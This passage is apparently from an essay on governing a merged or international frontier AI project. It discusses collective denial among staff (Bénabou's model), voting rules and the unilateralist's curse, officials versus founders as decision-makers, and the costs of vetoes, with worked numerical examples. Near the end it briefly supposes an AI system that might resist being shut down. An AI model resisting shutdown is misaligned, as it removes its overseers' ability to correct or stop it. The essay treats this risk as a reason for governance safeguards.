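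A merger would also leave worried staff with fewer options. Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic before giving up on both. If there were only one project, an unhappy researcher could not move to a more careful one, and would have to either stay and argue or leave frontier AI.

### How denial spreads

The people who stay may talk themselves out of bad news. The economist Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, built a model in which sensible people do this together. The members of a group work on a joint project and all receive the same news about whether it is sound. When the news is bad, each member accepts it or explains it away, then decides whether to keep working. Until the results arrive, members enjoy looking forward to success and suffer from dreading failure.

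In a made-up example, if everyone keeps working, a sound project gives each member 10 points and an unsound one takes 10 away. One-tenth of that result depends on the member's own work and nine-tenths on everyone else's. The effort of working takes away 0.5 points. The news is good 80% of the time. While they wait, members feel 0.12 points better for every point they expect to gain and 0.12 worse for every point they expect to lose.

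When bad news arrives, a member who denies it loses 1.5 points whatever the others do: 0.5 for the wasted effort and 1 for the harm that the member's own work causes. The benefit of denial depends on what the others do.

If the others accept the news, they stop working and there is nothing to dread. A member who denied it would get 1.2 points of pleasure from looking forward to gaining 10 points. That is less than 1.5, so the member accepts the news too.

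If the others deny the news, they carry on and the member loses 9 points. A member who accepts the truth dreads this loss, which feels like losing another 1.08 points. A member who denies it feels better, but is only 80% confident that the project is sound, because people who habitually explain away bad news can't fully trust their own good news. This member expects to gain 6 points on average, which adds 0.72 points of pleasure. Denial therefore makes the member feel 1.8 points better. That is more than 1.5, so the member joins in the denial.

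The same people can therefore settle into shared realism or shared denial, and either will last. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". Denial spreads this way only when it harms other people, because the harm makes the truth more painful for them to face. In a sports team, by contrast, a teammate's groundless optimism makes everyone play harder, which improves the team's real prospects and gives the others less reason to deny the truth.

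Whether people can leave also matters. In the example, a member who could resign and escape the loss would be almost 10 points better off facing the truth. But resigning from an AI company would not save anyone from a total catastrophe. Bénabou expects collective denial to be most common in ventures that are usually profitable but have a small chance of disaster, that use new and complicated technology, and that members can't easily leave. Frontier AI fits this description well.

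This challenges the assumption that people take more care when they share in the loss. In the model, a member who depends heavily on colleagues has more reason to deny the danger, because knowing about it would be frightening and useless. A leader who can stop the project has less reason to deny it. If nine-tenths of the result depended on the leader's own decision, the leader would lose 9.5 points through denial and gain at most 1.2. But Stockton Rush could have stopped any of Titan's dives, so that power doesn't guarantee realism.

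The leader's attitude matters even more because it spreads to subordinates. In a version of the model with a manager and workers, the manager's mistakes hurt the workers far more than the workers' mistakes hurt the manager. The workers therefore adopt the manager's attitude, whether realism or denial.

Evidence from finance fits the model. Bénabou cites research that found that, during the American housing bubble of the 2000s, managers who packaged mortgages for sale were more likely to buy a home at the peak than property lawyers or analysts of other industries, and slower to sell as prices fell. Employees of the energy company Enron kept an average of 58% of their pension portfolios in its shares, and most never moved the money before the company collapsed. These people had a great deal to lose and still misjudged the danger, though loyalty or inertia could explain some of what they did.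 Bénabou acknowledged in 2013 that nobody had formally studied this kind of self-deception across a whole firm.

AI companies don't seem to be in complete denial, given what their own scientists say in public. But staff could still explain away warnings about their company's next system, perhaps to escape the discomfort that Kulveit describes.

Bénabou proposes protecting dissent before there is any bad news. Once bad news arrives, a group in denial may unanimously want to silence whoever brings it up, even though every member would have voted for free speech at the start. Legal protection for whistleblowers, official devil's advocates and an independent press make it likely that the truth will come out anyway, so people gain less by denying it. A merged project would need these protections more than today's companies do, because it would have no competitors whose scientists could point out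 its mistakes, and secrecy might keep other critics away.

### One decision-maker or five

Voting can stop one person's mistake from becoming the project's decision. Suppose a project has five directors, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous step. The chance that the project approves the step depends on the voting rule and on whether the directors think independently.

| Who must approve | Dangerous step passes if directors judge independently | If they share one view half the time | If they always share one view |
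|---|---|---|---|
| One leader | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Any one of the five | 67% | 44% | 20% |
| A majority | 5.8% | 12.9% | 20% |
| All five | 0.03% | 10% | 20% |

If five directors judge independently, requiring all of them to agree is about 600 times safer than leaving the decision to one leader. If they share a view half the time, perhaps because they have all heard the same confident briefing, it is only twice as safe. Adding more directors would hardly help, because the step would still go ahead 10% of the time through the shared mistake alone. If the directors always think alike, voting makes no difference. Sorting and shared denial both make directors more likely to think alike.

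Letting any director launch is so dangerous because the most optimistic of the five makes the decision. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. If each of N people has a probability p of wrongly approving a step, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Even if everyone means well and judges correctly on average, the group will still act too often, because the highest estimate alone determines whether anyone acts. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits for hunting, thinking they could do little harm. They became one of the country's worst pests. Many other people could have introduced rabbits, and it took only one. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, compares the problem to an auction, where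 the winner, who valued the item more than anyone else did, may have paid too much.

Frontier AI has a similar problem today, since any leading company can launch a dangerous system whatever the others think. If five such companies each had a 20% chance of a wrong launch, merging them under one leader would reduce the overall chance from 67% to 20%, even if that leader was no wiser than the rest. This advantage of a sole developer is separate from the benefit of ending the race. Replacing the leader with a majority vote would reduce the chance to 5.8%, but only if the voters judged independently.

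Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to avoid the curse. People can pool their evidence, treat everyone else's restraint as a sign that their own judgment may be wrong, or hold a vote and accept the result. American microbiologists showed this kind of restraint in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until participants at a conference in February 1975 agreed on guidelines.

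*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that acting alone has a good historical record, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. Mavericks have achieved a great deal of progress that their contemporaries would have voted down. Daniel Ellsberg acted alone when he leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for America. Bostrom and colleagues suggest in their 2016 paper that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have discouraged independent thinking so strongly that a few reckless individuals were a useful corrective. Even if mavericks have a good record, it gives little reassurance when one failure could kill everyone. The record better supports protecting whistleblowers, who also act alone but usually to expose a danger.

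### Officials instead of founders

Officials from several states might run a joint international project, and early AI enthusiasts should be less common among them than among company founders. Founders had to believe in AI strongly enough to stake their careers on it, often when few others did, while governments appoint officials for other reasons. Officials would also be less likely to own shares in the project. Successionism should be rarer too, because its known supporters are mostly researchers and entrepreneurs, and elected politicians would struggle to defend it to voters. This is all conjecture, as nobody seems to have surveyed officials about these beliefs.

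Other beliefs may be just as common. Politicians also need confidence to reach the top, and they may overestimate their own judgement as much as the chief executives who held on to their share options. Officials could rely on state shelters. The conversation between Putin and Xi in 2025 shows that heads of state can be interested in living much longer, and they are often old enough that life-extending advances would have to come soon to help them.

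Some officials treat falling behind as the worst possible outcome. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in September 2026 that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters", Axios reported. A joint project that included China would remove that reason to rush, unless the member states began competing for control of the project. Officials who aren't responsible for a country's place in the race can sound very different. Huamani reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for "cast-iron guarantees" on the safety of AI in the same week as Bessent's remark.

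Including decision-makers of several nationalities would not make their judgements independent. Sun spent two weeks in China talking to people in the AI industry and to others, including relatives. She found a feeling similar to that in Silicon Valley, that technology follows a fixed course and people have to go along with it. She did not describe the views of Chinese leaders, but if Chinese and American officials shared this fatalism, they could make the same mistake for the same reason.

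A more practical problem is that the officials would all depend on the project's engineers for information. Suppose the engineers' safety report wrongly clears a dangerous system one time in ten. If every official trusts the report, they will approve a dangerous system at least one time in ten, even if launching it takes a unanimous vote. For five votes to be a better safeguard than one, member states would need their own experts, with direct access to the systems and no stake in the project's success.

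The choice of members also matters. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote limited to those able to take a step may lean towards approval, because people who thought the step was a bad idea never acquired the means to take it. A board made up of the states with leading AI programmes could have this bias. Adding countries that never tried to build frontier AI might correct some of it, and would also represent more of the people whose lives are at risk.

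### What a veto costs

States would probably insist on a veto over a project that could kill their citizens. Vetoes are very good at stopping dangerous steps, but they also stop safe ones, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If each of five members independently has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe step, at least one will block it 67% of the time.

In a rough base case, one proposed step in five would certainly kill everyone, taking 40 years of life from each person, and the others are safe and would each add 4 years. Each member judges independently and is wrong about 20% of deadly steps and 20% of safe ones. A majority vote then gains each person about 2.6 years per proposal on average. Requiring unanimity gains only about 1.0, hardly better than leaving the decision to one leader, because so many safe steps are rejected. If any member can launch a step alone, each person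 loses 2.2 years on average. With these figures, unanimity beats a majority vote only if more than about half of the proposals are deadly.

That comparison makes vetoes look worse than they are because it treats a rejected step as permanently lost. A project can vote again on a safe step it rejected, but it can't undo a fatal step it took. If members judged the step independently at each vote, a safe step would have a 70% chance of passing within three votes under unanimity, and a deadly one would have a 0.1% chance. The main drawback would then be delay, which harms people who die before the benefits arrive.

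Bénabou's model suggests another advantage of letting one person stop a project. That person can act on bad news, and so has less reason to ignore it than someone whose single vote probably won't matter.

States also use vetoes for reasons unrelated to the merits of a proposal. Five countries can veto UN Security Council resolutions, and in the Council's early years the Soviet Union often used its veto to keep new members out of the United Nations. Bostrom and colleagues think some vetoes reflect national interests, while others may reflect honest disagreement about the common good. A member of an AI project could hold up a safe and valuable step to win a concession on trade. If this kept happening, an impatient member with enough computing power might leave and build its own system, and the project would have a rival again.

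A project could limit these drawbacks by requiring unanimity only for steps it can't reverse, such as releasing a system that might resist being shut down, and deciding everything else by majority. It would then have to judge correctly which steps are irreversible, and optimism or misplaced confidence that the system can be controlled could affect that judgement too.
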